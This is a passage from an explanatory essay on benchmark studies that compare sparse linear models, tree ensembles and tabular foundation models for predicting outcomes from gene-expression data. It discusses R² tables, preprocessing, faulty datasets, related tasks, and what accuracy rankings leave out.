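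The team tuned the conventional methods with 50 random settings inside each of five training folds. It reports R², the share of the outcome's variance that a method explains on samples it did not train on. The last column of the table compares each method's squared error, calculated from R², with the elastic net's.

| Method | Mean R² | Squared error relative to the elastic net |
|---|---|---|
| GeneICL, several predictions averaged | 0.274 | 1.6% lower |
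| TabFM (foundation model, 1.65 billion parameters) | 0.268 | 0.8% lower |
| Elastic net | 0.262 | – |
| TabPFN-3 (foundation model) | 0.248 | 1.9% higher |
| CatBoost | 0.207 | 7.5% higher |
| LightGBM | 0.202 | 8.1% higher |
| Random forest | 0.186 | 10.3% higher |
| Always predicting the mean | 0 | 36% higher |

A tuned linear model predicted better than a tuned forest and two tuned boosting programs. Only two black boxes beat it, both by less than 2%. GeneICL's R² had a standard deviation of 0.005 across training runs, so its lead of 0.012 over the elastic net is not large. Bohl and colleagues call the margin over linear baselines small and leave open whether it reflects a limit on what can be learned from a few hundred gene profiles or a limit of current models.

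An R² of 0.262 corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of at least about 0.36, if the elastic net's accuracy is typical of what is achievable on these data. Hastie and colleagues thought explaining 20% of the variance was typical for noisy observational data, so these tasks are representative of the problems they had in mind.

Several groups have trained networks with up to 147 million parameters on large collections of gene readings, without using any outcomes. Bohl and colleagues also tested whether the output of such networks describes a sample better than its raw gene readings. They fed each sample through five of the networks and fitted a linear model with elastic net penalties to the output. The R² ranged from 0.111 to 0.188, while the elastic net fitted directly to the gene readings reached 0.262, so using the networks lost information that mattered for these outcomes.

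Before fitting any conventional method, the team converted the gene readings to principal components and kept those that together explained 90% of the variance. The elastic net chose among these components, so even its shortest equations depend on all the genes. These results therefore don't show that an equation using only a few genes predicts well.

The conversion to components also meant that the forest could not use a rule such as "gene A above 2.1," because gene A is spread across many components. The elastic net loses much less, because a weighted sum of components is still a weighted sum of genes. The comparison is fair in that every method got the same input, but a forest that split on genes might have done better or worse.

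Dropping the minor components seems to help. On two separate regression tasks that the team used during development, GeneICL's R² was 0.629 with the components that explain 90% of the variance and 0.506 with all components.

The 25 tasks also amount to fewer than 25 independent tests. Ten of them cover different drugs tested on cells from one group of leukemia patients, and another ten cover different drugs tested on one collection of cancer cell lines. If linear models suit those two sets of cells, they will do well on 20 of the 25 tasks.

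The team also screened the smaller clinical studies it took from a public archive, dropping any whose outcome TabPFN-3 could hardly predict. This screening removes hopeless tasks on which every method would tie, but it may also slightly favor methods that resemble TabPFN-3.

### Inflation, where the forest won

Random forests predict more accurately than sparse models on some problems with many predictors. The best-known example is in *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* (2021), where Marcelo Medeiros and three co-authors forecast US inflation from a large set of monthly economic series. They compared a random forest with shrinkage methods such as the lasso and ridge, and with simple benchmarks that are usually hard to beat. The forest was the most accurate.

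They attributed its success to how it selects variables and to possible nonlinear relationships between past economic conditions and inflation. A linear equation can't capture nonlinear relationships, however many predictors it uses, but a small model with curves might capture some of them.

This setting also suits a forest better than gene data does. Decades of monthly records provide hundreds of observations for learning nonlinear relationships, and economic series carry many faint signals, which forests could exploit in Shen and Xiu's simulations. Medeiros and his co-authors used data that ended in 2015, so their result does not show how the forest would have handled the price surge of 2021 and 2022.

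### Easy outcomes and faulty tables

A method's score depends heavily on what it has to predict. López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues (2026), in *TabOmics*, tested a foundation model for very wide biological tables on 46 classification tasks with up to 57,133 predictors. Their best version had a mean area under the ROC curve of 0.943, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best mean in the study by Bohl and colleagues was only 0.742, on 27 classification tasks.

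Better models are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Bohl and colleagues mostly chose clinical outcomes that doctors would like to know in advance, such as whether a cancer will return or a patient will respond to a drug. Most tasks in the other study involve predicting a tumor's subtype, and biologists often define subtypes by the same measurements used as predictors.

In the breast cancer tasks, for example, the subtype labels come from the readings of about 50 genes known as PAM50. TabOmics scored some of these genes among the most important. López-García and colleagues rightly describe this as agreement with the definition of the labels, not as an independent biological finding. When a rule based on 50 genes determines the label, an accurate model with at most 50 genes exists by construction. Finding one is therefore little evidence that sparse models can accurately predict outcomes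 such as survival, which no short list of genes defines.

(TabOmics can predict only categories in its released form, so it adds nothing on regression.)

Faulty data can also distort a comparison. In one of the original tasks, models had to identify types of lower-grade glioma, a brain tumor, from DNA methylation (chemical marks on DNA), and all of them did about as badly as guessing. Earlier research had shown that methylation does distinguish types of glioma, so López-García and colleagues checked the data file.

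In the other four cancers from the same source, patients with similar methylation also had similar gene activity, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.34. In the glioma file the correlation was −0.012, the same as after shuffling the patients at random. The methylation readings apparently didn't belong to the patients they were listed under. The team couldn't find the cause, so it dropped that task and another that used the same readings. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues use a table for the same cancer, but they rebuilt its methylation readings from the original source.

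All the methods tied on the glioma task, but only because there was nothing to learn, so the tie is not evidence that simple models match black boxes.

Poor data sets are common in general. *Beyond IID* (2026) examined 1,128 data sets for a new benchmark and kept 142. Most of the rejected data sets were duplicates, did not represent a real application, or did not come from a prediction problem.

The same study tested how much the results depend on how researchers divide the data into training and test sets. A random division suits a problem in which new cases resemble the old ones. If the goal is to predict for a new hospital or patient, all cases from one hospital or patient should be in the same set. The study compared eleven models, including a linear model, a forest and three foundation models. The foundation models did best on small tables with random divisions and remained competitive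 on tables with more than 100 predictors. On tables divided by group, they did worse than boosted trees and conventional neural networks.

Bohl and colleagues trained and tested within a single cohort in every task, and they note that they did not test how the methods perform when the cohort or measuring equipment changes. The rat experiment has the same limitation. A short gene-based equation that predicts as accurately as a black box in one lab may therefore not do so in another.

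Even *Beyond IID* leaves out problems as small as the rat experiment, because it requires at least 100 training observations. It also groups together all tables with more than 100 predictors, whether they have 200 observations or 200,000.

### What a ranking leaves out

A rank shows which method did better but not by how much. In the results of Bohl and colleagues, a conventional neural network had a slightly better average rank than the random forest over all the classification and regression tasks, 12.2 against 12.7. Yet its mean R² on the regression tasks was 0.016, and the forest's was 0.186. The network probably failed badly on a few tasks, since R² has no lower limit and one very low score can pull down the mean. Someone who needs one method for many problems would want to know about such failures, which the average rank doesn't show.

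Averages of scores have the opposite weakness, because a few data sets can determine the result. In the ranking of Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues, the lasso has a slightly better mean rank and a better median score than the forest, but the forest has the better mean score. This pattern suggests that the lasso did a little better on a typical data set and much worse on some.

The ranking also depends on the measure of accuracy. On the 48 tasks with two categories, ridge had a mean rank of 11.3 when the team judged how well each method ordered the cases by risk, but worsened to 14.4 when the team judged the predicted probabilities. With the same change, one of the support vector machines improved from 12.3 to 7.8.

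A model's rank also depends on which other models are included. If five similar foundation models each predict slightly better than the elastic net on a data set, the elastic net ranks sixth, although only one kind of method beat it. Five of the 21 models in the main ranking of Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues are foundation models. Two of them are versions of the same model, and each beat the other about half the time.

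Neither that study nor the one by Bohl and colleagues includes best subset selection, the relaxed lasso, a split ensemble or an additive model with curves. The simple models in both are penalized linear models and, in the larger study, a single tree. Beating these models doesn't show that a black box can beat the best small models.

Another problem is that some of the tasks use related data. Twelve of the 94 tasks use DNA from the same collection of people, and others share molecules, cells or patients. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues recalculated their ratings so that each group of related tasks counted as one, which reduced the 94 tasks to 42 units under the strictest grouping. Four of the top five models stayed the same, so the study's main conclusions do not depend on counting the same people 12 times.

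The most serious omission for judging whether short models predict worse is the number of predictors each model keeps. Ridge keeps every predictor, so its good results on a table with 13,242 predictors show that shrinkage works well there, but are no evidence of how well short equations predict. The elastic net can also keep a large share of the predictors.

Even the lasso may not be usefully sparse. When predictors outnumber observations, it can keep about as many predictors as there are observations. With 366 observations, each round of five-fold cross-validation trains on about 293, so the lasso's equation could have nearly 300 terms. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues tried lasso penalties spanning six orders of magnitude and chose the one that predicted best. Choosing the penalty for prediction tends to give long equations.

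A ranking by accuracy would place the lasso and uniLasso close together whenever their errors are similar, even if uniLasso's equation is much shorter.

The main results table of Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues gives ranks, scores and running times for each model, but not how many predictors each one kept. The table of Bohl and colleagues has a model size column, which lists millions of parameters for the neural networks and a dash for the elastic net.

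Fitting the lasso over a range of penalties produces equations of many lengths, from one predictor to hundreds, in a single quick run. A benchmark could therefore easily report the missing test errors for the equations with 5, 10 and 20 predictors alongside the error of the most accurate one. If the short equations were partially refitted, as in the relaxed lasso, readers could see how much accuracy they would lose by stopping at ten predictors and compare that loss with the gap to the best black box.
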